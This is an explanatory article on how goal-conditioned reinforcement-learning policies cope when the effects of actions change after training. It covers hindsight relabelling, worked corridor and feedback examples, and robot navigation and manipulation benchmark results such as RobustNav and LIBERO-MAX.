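# Robustness of goal-conditioned policies to changes in environment dynamics and in what actions do

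## What is a goal-conditioned policy, and what can change after training?

A goal-conditioned policy is a learned rule that takes the current situation and a goal and returns an action. A single policy can drive a robot to the fridge, the front door or any other spot in a flat, whereas an ordinary policy serves only one task. Researchers usually train goal-conditioned policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, often in simulation. A policy can perform worse if the same actions have different effects after training, for example because the floor is icy or a motor has failed.

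### A robot that must reach a spot

The *state* s of a small wheeled robot in a flat describes its situation at one moment, here its position and heading. Its *actions* a are the commands it can issue. The simple navigation robots tested in *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) had four: move ahead 0.25 m, rotate left 30 degrees, rotate right 30 degrees, and "end", which declares the task finished. The *transition dynamics* p(s' | s, a) are the probabilities of each next state s' after action a in state s. The next state is uncertain because motors are imprecise. In training, the robots' moves covered 0.25 m on average, with a spread of 5 mm. Walls are also part of the dynamics, since a robot that moves ahead into one stays where it is.

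The *reward* is a number that the environment gives at each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task). Later rewards are usually discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. A *policy* π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training adjusts it to increase the expected return.

The policy then takes the goal g as another input and is written π(a | s, g). *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes goals that are a point in space, an object of some category ("refrigerator") or a type of area ("kitchen"), any of which a designer can specify with an image or a sentence. A common reward only indicates whether the goal has been reached. For example, in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues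 (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a random target, with a reward of 0 whenever the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise.

In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a slightly different reward, (1 − γ) times the probability of reaching the goal on the next step. They proved that the expected return of taking action a in state s then equals the probability of being at the goal at a future time, with later times weighted less. So a policy that picks actions with high expected return picks those most likely, under p, to lead to the goal.

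### Learning from goals the robot missed

With a 0/−1 reward, engineers don't have to design a reward for every task, but an untrained robot almost always receives −1. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each action flips one bit in a row of n bits and the goal is a random target pattern. Beyond about 40 bits, a standard learner will never reach the target by chance, so it has nothing to learn from.

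Their remedy, hindsight relabelling, reuses a trajectory as if the state it reached had been the goal. A hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net has still learned how to score in a net placed further right. Suppose the wheeled robot's goal is a spot 1 m straight ahead, anything within 0.2 m counts as arrival, and the untrained policy steers the robot off to the left.

| Step | Action | Position afterwards (metres ahead, metres left) | Reward for the original goal (1, 0) | Reward for the relabelled goal (0.5, 0.25) |
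|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move ahead | (0.25, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | move ahead | (0.5, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 3–5 | rotate left, three times | (0.5, 0) | −1 each | −1 each |
| 6 | move ahead | (0.5, 0.25) | −1 | 0 |

The episode is six identical failures under the original goal but a successful demonstration of reaching a spot ahead and to the left under the relabelled one. The learner stores both versions. It can also relabel with states from the middle of the trajectory, and *GCHR* (2025) lists this variant alongside relabelling with the final state. On the bit-flipping problem, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the same learning algorithm handled at most 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

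Their justification is that the goal influences which actions the robot takes but not the dynamics. The same commands would have turned the wheels the same way under another goal, so each recorded step remains a valid sample of p whatever goal the learner attaches to it. But the step is a sample of p only. If the left turn later stops working, the six commands in the table carry the robot to a point 0.75 m straight ahead, and the "successful demonstration" misses its goal by about 35 cm.

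### Two kinds of change in what actions do

A *dynamics shift* replaces the transition probabilities p with p', where p'(s' | s, a) differs from p(s' | s, a) for at least some states and actions. The states, action labels, goals and reward stay the same. The source is the environment with p, and the target is the one with p'. Because the policy doesn't take p as an input, it still chooses actions the same way for a given state and goal after the shift, and only the consequences of those actions differ.

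An *action-semantics shift* is the special case

p'(s' | s, a) = p(s' | s, m(a)),

where m takes the label that the policy issues and returns the action whose effect follows. The physics of the world is intact, but the labels no longer mean what they did. Zeng, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Forward by Moving Backward*, call the usual premise that this never happens, apart from minor motor noise, the "action-stability assumption". The function m can do several things:

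- It can swap labels, so that m(left) = right and m(right) = left. A game controller with an inverted stick does this.
- It can rescale them, m(a) = k·a, like a computer mouse after somebody has doubled the pointer speed.
- It can add an offset, m(a) = a + b, like a shopping trolley that always pulls to one side.
- It can disable an action, so that m(a) is "do nothing". A dead key on a keyboard is the everyday case.

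Rescaling or offsetting a command may produce a motion that has no label on the robot's menu, such as "move 0.45 m", so p has to cover all physical motions, not just the listed ones.

These cases differ in how much a perfect response could recover. If m only shuffles labels, it has an inverse, and issuing m⁻¹(a) wherever the old policy would have issued a restores the old behaviour exactly, because p'(s' | s, m⁻¹(a)) = p(s' | s, a). Every goal remains as reachable as before, and the agent lacks only knowledge of m. Some offsets are also shuffles. The robots of Zeng and colleagues could turn by any multiple of 30 degrees, so an offset of 90 degrees makes the 30-degree command do what the 120-degree command used to do, and shifts every other turn command in the same way. Disabling an action has no inverse. A robot that has lost its left turn can still face any direction, but it needs eleven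 right turns to replace one left turn. A robot that has lost "move ahead" cannot reach a new position under any policy.

Ice generally falls outside the formula. A robot on ice keeps sliding after the command ends, by an amount that depends on its speed and on where the ice is, and no m that is the same in every state can reproduce that. In simulation, the distinction is less clear, and the names of the changes can be misleading. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted to model friction, but their simulator did not support several friction zones in one scene, so they used a "motion bias" instead. Its constant form is formally an offset that changes every move by up to 0.15 m, or every turn by up to 15 degrees, for a whole episode. A second form draws the length of each move afresh. The average stays at 0.25 m, but the spread is 0.1 m, twenty times that of training, so the effect of any one move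 is less predictable. Their "motion drift" makes each move veer 10 degrees to one side, about 4 cm per step, which would put a robot that never corrected itself almost 0.9 m off course after twenty steps. Their "motor failure" disables one of the two turns.

### Changes to the view and to the goal

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes four types of difference between training and test environments, all of which a self-driving car encounters. A new road surface changes the dynamics, while new weather or light changes the observation, meaning what the sensors report about the state. A new city changes the starting states, and a new destination changes the reward. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) likewise treats a change of goal as a change of reward function.

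A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input and has been trained on many goals. It usually has no input for the road surface. If the camera lens is cracked, "move ahead" still moves the robot 0.25 m, but the policy may misjudge where the robot is. Either fault can leave the robot in the wrong room, so a failure count alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Few test environments change only the dynamics. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone. They attribute this to convenience, since changing how a simulator looks is easier than building one with adjustable physics.

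The label "robust to change" on a newer benchmark can mislead for the same reason. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) interrupts robot arms mid-task by, for example, moving the target, shifting the camera or inserting an obstacle, and success falls by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points across fourteen policies. The simulated physics stays the same throughout, so a relocated block is a new state under the old p. The result is therefore little evidence of how the policies would handle ice or dead motors.

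### Why tests of the same fault can disagree

Even among genuine dynamics shifts, the details of the test decide a good deal.

The first detail is whether the policy can observe what has changed. The dynamics can be written as p(s' | s, a, c), where the *context* c stands for properties such as friction or load that stay fixed for an episode. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, studied the case where c is hidden, such as a bat of unknown weight, a cup with an unknown amount of liquid, or an unfamiliar car. The policy can take c as an input if a designer can measure it. But if c is hidden and leaves no trace in the current state, a policy that sees only s and g must act identically on carpet and on polished wood. The evidence about c is then in the history of what the robot commanded and what happened next, which is why Peng and colleagues, who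 trained their puck-pushing arm under many randomly drawn dynamics, gave its policy a memory. Some hidden properties change during an episode, so they are not contexts in this strict sense. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) gives the example of a wheeled robot whose load is constant through an episode while the friction under its wheels changes with the terrain.

The size of a change also matters, mainly relative to the range covered in training. Zeng and colleagues trained with offsets of up to 0.05 m and 15 degrees and tested with offsets of up to 0.4 m and 180 degrees, which is a far harder test than drawing new offsets from the training range. A structural change, such as the loss of an action, may not fall on any scale that training covered. A large physical change may also be irrelevant to the policy. In the cart-pole task, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, Doshi-Velez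 and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length and noted that the best policy was still to push left if the pole falls left.

The timing of a change may also matter. When a change arrives mid-task, the robot already has actions queued, which should hurt performance, but it is also partway to its goal, which should help. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) ran each case three times with an identical history: once with no change, once with the change in place when the current instruction begins, and once with the change arriving while the arm is moving. The drop from the first run to the second measures the effect of the change itself, and any further difference in the third measures the effect of its timing. Changes to what the robot sees reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion. For physical changes, a group that includes a push on the arm and a block slipping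 from the gripper, timing had no detectable effect (a difference of −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +0.9). The push and the slip each happen once and leave the later dynamics unchanged, so these results don't show whether a motor that fails mid-task is worse than one that was dead from the start. There is reason to expect that it would be worse for a policy with a memory, because everything the policy has stored describes a working motor.

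### Robustness, adaptation and how to score them

*Robustness* is how well a policy performs after a shift when nothing in the policy changes. *Adaptation* means using evidence about the new dynamics to change behaviour, with or without changing the network's weights. The two can have different aims. If every move now carries the robot twice as far, a robust policy may reach the goal by taking small steps, whereas Zeng and colleagues want a policy that detects the change and arrives in half the time.

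The common term "zero-shot" covers both sides of this distinction. Kirk and colleagues use it for any test without prior training in the target environment, and they explicitly let a policy with memory adjust within the episode. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allowed about 166,000 steps of practice in the changed environment, without task rewards, before the scored attempts. Results under one of these protocols can't be used to predict results under the other.

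The main measure is the *success rate*, the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal. Anderson and colleagues insist that the robot must also signal that it has finished, since otherwise it gets credit for passing the target by accident. How close the robot must get varies a lot. Chattopadhyay and colleagues required it to come within 0.2 m of a point goal, while *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 m as typical for robots that follow spoken or written directions.

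Path efficiency comes in through a score called SPL, success weighted by path length, which Anderson and colleagues introduced. Over N episodes it is

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(Lᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and Lᵢ the length of the path taken. A robot that always arrives but travels twice the necessary distance scores 0.5, and so does one that travels perfectly and arrives half the time. For dynamics shifts SPL has an awkward blind spot. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that pausing and turning on the spot add nothing to path length. A robot that makes eleven right turns for every left turn it has lost can therefore keep a perfect SPL. The return does register the waste: with the 0/−1 reward and no discounting, it is simply minus the number of steps that end away from the goal.

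Whatever measure they use, most studies report a drop in performance from source to target. Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy acting at random has a drop of about zero, because it already performs poorly at the source. Real results show a milder version of this problem. Among the fourteen policies of Zhang and colleagues, SmolVLA had the smallest drop, 11.0 points, but its starting success rate was only 26.1%, and after the change it failed in 56.1% of the episodes it had solved before. MolmoAct2 dropped by more, 13.4 points from 80.3%, but failed in 20.8% of the episodes it had solved.

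## Why does a policy fail when its actions stop doing what they did?

A policy's weights encode which action labels led to which goals under the old dynamics, and they do not change when the dynamics do. How much performance drops depends on the change. A slippery floor may lower the success rate by a few percentage points, while swapping two action labels can make a trained policy far worse than one that acts at random.

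### What training stores

Many learning algorithms for goal-conditioned policies estimate Q*(s, a, g), the expected return of issuing action a in state s and then acting optimally towards g. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q*(s, a, g) = Σ p(s' | s, a) · [ r(s', g) + γ · max Q*(s', a', g) ],

where the sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over next actions a'. On their robot arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained one network, the critic, to satisfy a version of this equation on recorded steps, and another, the actor, to output actions that the critic scores highly. The old dynamics p enter the equation once for every step between s and the goal, but the finished critic holds only the resulting score for each state, action and goal. The actor holds even less, just the action to issue. (In a network with one output per action, the last layer even has separate weights for each label.)

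Eysenbach and colleagues train a critic without the Bellman equation. The critic represents each state-action pair as one vector and each goal as another, and training aligns the two when the goal followed the action in the data. If the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped after training, the vector for "left" still matches the goals that "left" used to reach.

Some methods have no critic at all. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, analyse a family in which a network learns to predict, from recorded trajectories, which action the agent took in s when it arrived at g after h steps. By Bayes' rule, the network's target is

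π(a | s, g, h) ∝ P(a | s, h) · P(g after h steps | s, a).

The last factor depends on p, so these policies also favour the labels that used to lead to g.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) studied the same weakness in simulated maze learners without a goal input. When a barrier blocks the usual route, a learner that stores only values has to make new trips before it chooses better at the start. One that stores p and computes values from it can switch as soon as it has learned about the barrier. The paper also tested learners that store how often each state is likely to follow the current one. Such a learner adjusts at once to a moved reward but not, in general, to a barrier. A goal-conditioned critic is closely related, since its scores are probabilities of future states. This is probably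 why a policy can adapt so easily to new goals but so poorly to new dynamics.

Part of what a critic has learned stays correct after a swap. If action a now does what m(a) did, the new optimal scores are Q*(s, m(a), g), so the best score available in each state is unchanged. Distances between states are also unchanged. Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the distance between two states as the minimum number of actions needed to get from one to the other. They estimate it from recorded trips, since a trip of n steps means the distance is at most n. These limits all remain valid after a swap, and only their separate model of what each action does needs relearning. If the robot loses its left turn, however, some limits become wrong, because trips recorded as one step now take eleven.

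### A corridor with a pit

A corridor of seven cells is simple enough that we can calculate the damage exactly. Cell 0 is a pit, cell 6 is the goal, and the robot starts in cell 3. Its actions are "left" and "right", and each move has a 0.1 probability of slipping and sending the robot one cell the opposite way. An episode ends at the pit or the goal, so the trained policy always issues "right".

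This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler wins or loses one dollar at a time until reaching a target or going broke. The derivation follows Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*. Let u be the probability that a move takes the robot towards the goal, d = 1 − u the probability that it takes it towards the pit, and r = d/u. After one move the robot is in a neighbouring cell and the problem starts afresh, so the probability Pᵢ of success from cell i satisfies

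Pᵢ = u·Pᵢ₊₁ + d·Pᵢ₋₁.

Rearranging gives Pᵢ₊₁ − Pᵢ = r·(Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁), which means that each successive gain is r times the one before. Adding up the gains, with P₀ = 0 and P₆ = 1, gives

Pᵢ = (1 − rⁱ) / (1 − r⁶), or i/6 if r = 1.

From cell 3 this simplifies to P₃ = 1/(1 + r³).

| Policy and corridor | u | r | Success from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "right", slip 0.1 (training) | 0.9 | 1/9 | 729/730, or 99.9% |
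| Always "right", slip 0.3 | 0.7 | 3/7 | 343/370, or 92.7% |
| Always "right", labels swapped, slip 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 1/730, or 0.1% |
| Random moves, any of these corridors | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |

Tripling the slip rate lowers the success rate by only seven percentage points because "right" is still the better label in every cell. The policy does become slower, averaging 6.4 moves per episode instead of 3.7. These figures are its average progress per episode, 6·P₃ − 3 cells, divided by its average progress per move, u − d cells.

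Swapping the labels has the same effect as a slip rate of 0.9. The corridor is no harder than in training, since always issuing "left" would succeed 729 times in 730. But the trained policy always issues "right", so it succeeds 365 times less often than random moves. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no discounting, an accurate critic before the swap would have scored "right" in cell 3 at 0.999, and "left" followed by the usual policy at 0.989. After the swap, the true value of always issuing "right" is 0.001, but the critic still scores it at 0.999.

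The shift also changes which states the policy encounters. The robot visits cell 1 in 1.2% of episodes in training, 17% at a slip rate of 0.3, and 99.9% after the swap. At the higher slip rate, visiting cell 1 more often does no extra harm, since the same label is right everywhere. In a richer environment, a neural network may have learned very little about a state that came up in one out of eighty training episodes.

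### What recorded trips are evidence of

Suppose the corridor robot has recorded a trip from cell 3 to cell 6 by three "right" moves. After "left" and "right" are swapped, changing the goal attached to this record can't correct it, because each step now has only a 10% chance of happening as recorded. Renaming the actions does correct it, since "left, left, left" is a valid record of the same trip in the new corridor. If the slip rate rises instead, renaming doesn't help, because every recorded step can still happen but the data contain too few slips.

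Relabelled data can also be misleading about the dynamics that produced them. The argument that a recorded step is a fair sample of p under any goal assumes that the choice of goal doesn't depend on the outcome, but hindsight relabelling picks a goal that the robot went on to reach. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls the result survivorship bias. In the corridor, a slip from cell 1 ends in the pit, so no trip relabelled with goal 6 includes a slip from cell 1. These trips alone suggest a slip rate of zero there, whether the true rate is 0.1 or 0.3.

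In one test, a simulated robot could take a short path past a spot with a 75% chance of stopping it, or a longer, safe path. With hindsight relabelling, it learned to take the short path and succeeded less often than a robot trained without relabelling. This bias towards risky paths is absent in deterministic environments, and reweighting the data corrects it in stochastic ones. None of the tests changed the environment's dynamics, but a policy that already runs close to hazards presumably has less room for error when the floor gets slippery.

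Štrupl and colleagues proved that policies trained to predict recorded actions behave near-optimally if the dynamics are close enough to deterministic. They also give an example with random dynamics where an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities appears to make the success of the resulting policy jump. In that example, the policy is retrained after the change. If the policy is instead frozen and runs for a fixed number of steps, its success probability is a sum of products of transition probabilities, so it varies continuously with them, though it can still fall steeply.

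### Why feedback tolerates weak motors but not reversed ones

The corridor policy copes with extra slips because it takes the current cell as an input and so responds to wherever the last move ended. A robot on a line with a continuous command shows how far such feedback can go. Let e be the remaining distance to the goal, negative if the robot has overshot. The policy commands a move of k·e, and the motor turns this into a move of b·k·e, which leaves an error of

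e' = (1 − bk)·e.

If training at b = 1 produces a gain of k = 0.5, the error halves at every step. If b then changes, each step multiplies the error by 1 − b/2, so the error keeps shrinking for any b between 0 and 4.

| Motor strength b | Error multiplier per step | Error after five steps, from 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.24 m |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 0.03 m |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.03 m, on the far side |
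| −0.1 | 1.05 | 1.28 m |
| −1 | 1.5 | 7.6 m |

A motor three times as strong makes the robot overshoot, but the robot still ends up as close to the goal as it did in training. A motor that runs backwards, even at a tenth of its original strength, drives the robot away from the goal, because each correction increases the error and makes the next correction larger. Feedback can therefore compensate for a wide range of changes in the size of an action's effect, but not for a change in its sign.

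Suppose a policy commands a move that covers a fraction k of the remaining distance to the goal at each step, with k = 0.5. A constant pull of c metres per step then leaves a standing error of 2c. If the robot only has to come within 20 cm of the goal, a 5 cm pull is harmless but a 15 cm pull isn't. In two dimensions, a motor may push at an angle θ to the commanded direction, and the error is then multiplied by √(1 − 2k·cos θ + k²) at each step. For k = 0.5, this factor is below 1, and the error shrinks, when θ is less than about 75 degrees. The largest offsets that Zeng and colleagues tested were near 180 degrees, which effectively reverses the commanded motion.

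People show a similar asymmetry. *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* suggests why reversing prisms are harder to get used to than goggles that magnify or displace the view. Only the prisms flip the sign of the relation between a motor command and the resulting error, so the brain has to re-estimate that relation. The participants learned to correct their arm movements under reversal, which a frozen policy cannot do.

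Even for changes of size, feedback has limits:

- **Delay.** If each command depends on a measurement that is one step old, the error shrinks only for b between 0 and 2. With a delay of two steps the upper limit is 1.24, so a motor 25% stronger than in training is enough to make the robot swing ever more widely around its goal.
- **Irreversible states.** Feedback can't correct an error that ends the episode. If the robot starts in cell 1 of the corridor, next to the pit, raising the slip rate from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts success from 89% to 57%.
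- **Long horizons.** If every step carries a risk of an unrecoverable error, raising that risk from 0.1% to 1% reduces success over 100 steps from 90% to 37%. A time limit can also run out first. At b = 0.1 the error does shrink, but 36% of it remains after 20 steps.

### Training on distant goals

Feedback of this kind requires a policy that responds properly to both its state and its goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that the choice of relabelled goals affects how well a policy does this. They trained policies on goals at various distances in time, then had an ideal planner give each policy a series of nearby subgoals, so the test was equally hard for all of them. Policies that imitated recorded actions were much worse at reaching these subgoals if they had been trained on distant goals. The drop was smaller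 for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that a distant goal reveals little about which action to take now. A robot that has to place three cubes can do so in six orders, all with the same final arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't determine which cube to pick up first. They proved that the mutual information I(A; G | S), which measures how much the goal reveals about the action once the state is known, can't increase as the goal moves further into the future. They also bounded how far a trained policy π* can depart from β, the average behaviour in the data regardless of goal:

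E[ D(π*, β)² ] ≤ E[ Δ² ] / (8α²) + I(A; G | S).

Here D is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, Δ is the gap in value between the best and worst actions, and α sets how closely the policy sticks to the data. Pure imitation has only the second term, which is consistent with its larger losses. When the reward for reaching a goal is discounted, both terms shrink as goals get more distant.

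Researchers measured how strongly a trained network's action changes after a small change in each input. Training on distant goals made the action less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, even when the test goal was close. They then trained policies to match the state sensitivity of a policy that had learned only from nearby goals. Success at arranging three cubes rose from 4% to 30%, and at moving one cube with two others present from 18% to 74%. Penalising all state sensitivity equally left the three-cube result at 4 to 5%. This is good evidence that the pattern of sensitivity affects performance, although the measure is local and doesn't estimate mutual information directly.

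All these tests kept the dynamics fixed, so they don't show that a goal-sensitive policy is more robust to a dynamics shift. There is a clear reason to doubt that it is more robust to swapped labels, because renaming the actions in a dataset doesn't change the mutual information, and a policy that follows its goal closely before the swap will move in the wrong direction just as consistently after it.

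The robot on a line gives a rough prediction for changes in the size of an action's effect. If its policy has separate sensitivities to the goal position g and its own position x, it commands k₁·g − k₂·x. The robot then comes to rest at (k₁/k₂)·g whatever the motor strength b, provided that b·k₂ is between 0 and 2. A policy with too little goal sensitivity therefore stops short even under the original dynamics, and changing the motor strength within this range doesn't move its stopping point. Greater sensitivity to its own position narrows the range of motor strengths the policy can tolerate. For example, raising k₂ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the upper limit on b from 4 to 2.5. Whether large networks behave this way is untested.

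## How much success do policies lose when the dynamics change?

In RobustNav, a benchmark by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, trained navigation policies lose about three to seven percentage points of success when the robot moves slightly too far or veers to one side, and almost 80 points when one of its two turning commands stops working. Most other large tests of goal-directed robots move objects or degrade the camera image but don't change what actions do.

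### Biased, drifting and broken motors

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their policies in 60 simulated flats and tested them in 15 new ones. In the point-goal task, the robot has to reach a given spot, and a GPS and compass sensor gives the spot's position relative to the robot. In the object-goal task, the robot has no GPS and has to find an object from one of 12 categories, such as a television, and stop within 1 m of it with the object in view. All the policies learned by reinforcement learning, for about 75 million steps on point goals and 300 million on object goals. Each policy has a memory of the current episode.

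The test consisted of 1,100 point-goal and 1,095 object-goal episodes of at most 300 steps. The policies were frozen. The benchmark allows practice in the changed environment, but the researchers tried that only against visual faults. The table gives average percentages over three runs for robots with an ordinary colour camera.

| Condition | Point goal: success | Point goal: SPL | Object goal: success | Object goal: SPL |
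|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.0 | 83.5 | 31.8 | 14.5 |
| Constant bias in moves or turns | 92.3 | 77.5 | 30.5 | 13.2 |
| Random move and turn sizes | 95.7 | 77.1 | 33.2 | 14.9 |
| Drift of 10 degrees | 95.9 | 76.3 | 28.6 | 13.3 |
| Noise model fitted to a real robot | 95.2 | 67.5 | 32.5 | 11.7 |
| One turning command disabled | 20.8 | 17.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

The point-goal robots handle the milder changes well, as expected with feedback, because they get a new position reading after every step. A 10-degree drift is also far below the roughly 75 degrees at which the previous section's simple policy stops converging on its goal. The object-goal results are harder to interpret because these robots fail two times out of three even without a change. Each of their success rates has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and drift is the only milder change that lowers success by clearly more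 than that.

For point goals, changes in dynamics also make robots take less direct routes when they succeed, which the success rate doesn't measure. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of successful episodes, which is 0.84 without a change, 0.80 under drift and 0.71 under the noise model fitted to a real robot.

Drift also lowers success more on longer routes. Robots with a depth sensor still succeed about 99% of the time when their camera lens is dirty. Adding drift to the dirty lens lowers their success by 0.6 points on routes of up to 2.3 m, 1.7 points on medium routes and 10.5 points on routes longer than 4.4 m. Adding random move and turn sizes instead lowers success by 2.6 to 4.1 points, and the loss is no larger on long routes. Perhaps random errors partly cancel, whereas drift pulls the robot to the same side at every step.

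In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' point-goal results, a depth sensor helps with a visual fault but not with changed dynamics, although they write that it consistently improves resistance to both. Drift lowers success by 5.7 points for robots with depth and by 3.0 points for those without it. With one turn disabled, both groups succeed about 21% of the time, since a sensor can't restore the missing turn. With a dirty lens, the depth sensor raises success from 35% to 99% because it can supply information that the camera has lost.

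### Why one dead command does so much damage

A robot that can't turn left can still reach its goals by turning right instead. The longest test routes are 9.6 m, or 39 forward moves, so the 300-step limit leaves time to replace more than 20 left turns with eleven right turns each. The policies evidently don't do this often enough, because if they did it regularly, far more than a fifth of the robots should have arrived. The successful runs have an average path efficiency of 0.86, about the same as without the fault, but this alone doesn't show how they succeeded, because SPL ignores turning on the spot. Most of them are probably episodes that needed few or no left turns.

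A robot can get stuck repeating the disabled turn. After each attempt it receives almost the same image and position as before, so the policy is likely to choose the same turn again. The policy's memory could break this loop, since it holds a record of commands that had no effect, but training did not reward the policy for using it that way. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, designed an agent to detect this kind of fault. The benchmark's behavioural measurements cover only drift and visual faults, so they can't confirm this explanation.

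Those measurements do show how drift causes failures. The robots collide with walls and furniture more often and don't get as close to the goal. Drift combined with a blurred or noisy camera image causes more collisions than either fault alone.

Stopping at the wrong time is mainly a problem for the object-goal robots, which sometimes declare the task finished when the object is out of range and sometimes carry on when it is in range. To measure how much these errors reduce success, Chattopadhyay and colleagues had the simulator end each episode as soon as the object came into range. Success rose by 7.1 points under unchanged conditions, 7.8 under drift, and 13.9 under drift combined with a blurred image. Drift therefore has little effect on stopping, and the blur causes most of the extra stopping errors.

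### Events that leave the physics alone

In LIBERO-MAX, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, robot arms receive their goals as written instructions. Each case consists of two runs with identical actions until the gripper nears the relevant object. One run then continues undisturbed, while in the other a single event permanently changes the scene. The benchmark has 1,000 cases for each of eight events. The published losses, averaged over the fourteen policies, are as follows.

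| Event | Average loss (points) | Range over policies | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | 39.9 | 23.9 to 52.5 | State |
| Sensor noise begins | 29.7 | 17.3 to 67.9 | Observation |
| Receptacle moves | 27.9 | 13.8 to 52.4 | State |
| Camera shifts | 25.8 | −0.9 to 55.9 | Observation |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | 11.8 | 3.5 to 26.3 | State and view |
| Obstacle appears | 4.5 | 1.8 to 8.3 | State |
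| Colours change | 4.0 | 0.0 to 24.4 | Observation |
| Lighting changes | 1.3 | −0.7 to 7.6 | Observation |

None of these events is a dynamics shift, though the obstacle comes close, because a motion that used to work now ends in a collision. This would count as a change in p if the state description left the obstacle out, but the policies have cameras, so they can observe it. The obstacle is also one of the mildest events on the list.

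On 300 of the sensor-noise cases, Zhang and colleagues cleaned up corrupted images before passing them to a policy called X-VLA. Success after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7% without retraining. Cleaning the images can work here because X-VLA's actions still have the same effects as in training, but it wouldn't help a robot whose motor had failed.

They also tested whether policies fail because they react too late, which is evidently not the main problem. Many of these policies plan several actions at once and execute them before observing the scene again, so they may carry out old plans after the scene has changed. When the researchers varied the number of actions between observations for four policies, success after an event stayed 11.1 to 23.0 points below the undisturbed runs at all 18 settings. Observing more often sometimes lowered success. X-VLA succeeded in 10.8% of the disturbed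 cases when it observed the scene after every two actions and 39.2% when it did so after every 16.

These policies were also trained differently from RobustNav's. Zhang and colleagues say that two of the fourteen, Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM, were trained on demonstrations. Their descriptions of most of the others mention methods for fitting recorded actions, and none mentions reinforcement learning, so all fourteen probably learned by imitation. Their average loss of 18 points is much larger than the loss that drift causes for the RobustNav robots, but the two groups faced different changes in different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of training makes policies more robust to a given dynamics shift.

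### A change from the start or a change mid-motion

Zhang and colleagues tested three policies with the camera shifted either mid-task or before the first action. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of cases with the original view, 12.4% when the camera moved mid-task, and 1.3% when it moved before the first action. The other two policies also did better with the later shift, by about 4 percentage points each. But the earlier shift alters everything the robot does, so the runs with early and late shifts have different histories.

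CALVIN-MAX, by Pakdamansavoji, removes this difference with the three matched runs described earlier. Each task is a chain of five instructions, and the change affects one of them. Across the ten policies, success on that instruction is 69.9% without a change, 60.5% when the change is present from the start, and 63.0% when it arrives mid-motion. Working in the changed scene thus lowers success by 9.3 points, and the later timing offsets 2.4 of those points, leaving a total loss of 6.9 (the figures are rounded). Individual policies lose between 4.4 and 9.9 points when the change arrives mid-motion, and between 6.0 and 13.1 when it is present from the start.

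These losses look small next to those in LIBERO-MAX, but scoring explains part of the difference. The change took place in only 45% to 81% of a policy's cases. The other cases, where for instance an earlier instruction in the chain had already failed, count as unaffected and lower the average loss. CALVIN-MAX also scores each short instruction separately.

The timing benefit, which is limited to changes in what the robot sees, comes mostly from sensor noise and distracting objects. Pakdamansavoji considered two explanations. A robot in mid-motion may still have a queue of actions that it planned from a clear view. Its arm is also already partway to the object, and its memory holds earlier images. He tested the second explanation with a rewinding test, which works as follows:

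1. The robot begins the instruction in the original scene, and the view changes while the arm is moving.
2. The simulator returns the arm and the policy's memory to where they were at the start of the instruction but leaves the view changed.
3. The policy tries again from there.

If the benefit of a late change comes from progress already made, rewinding should remove it. It did for all ten policies, whose success rates were 3.0 to 20.4 points higher without rewinding than with it.

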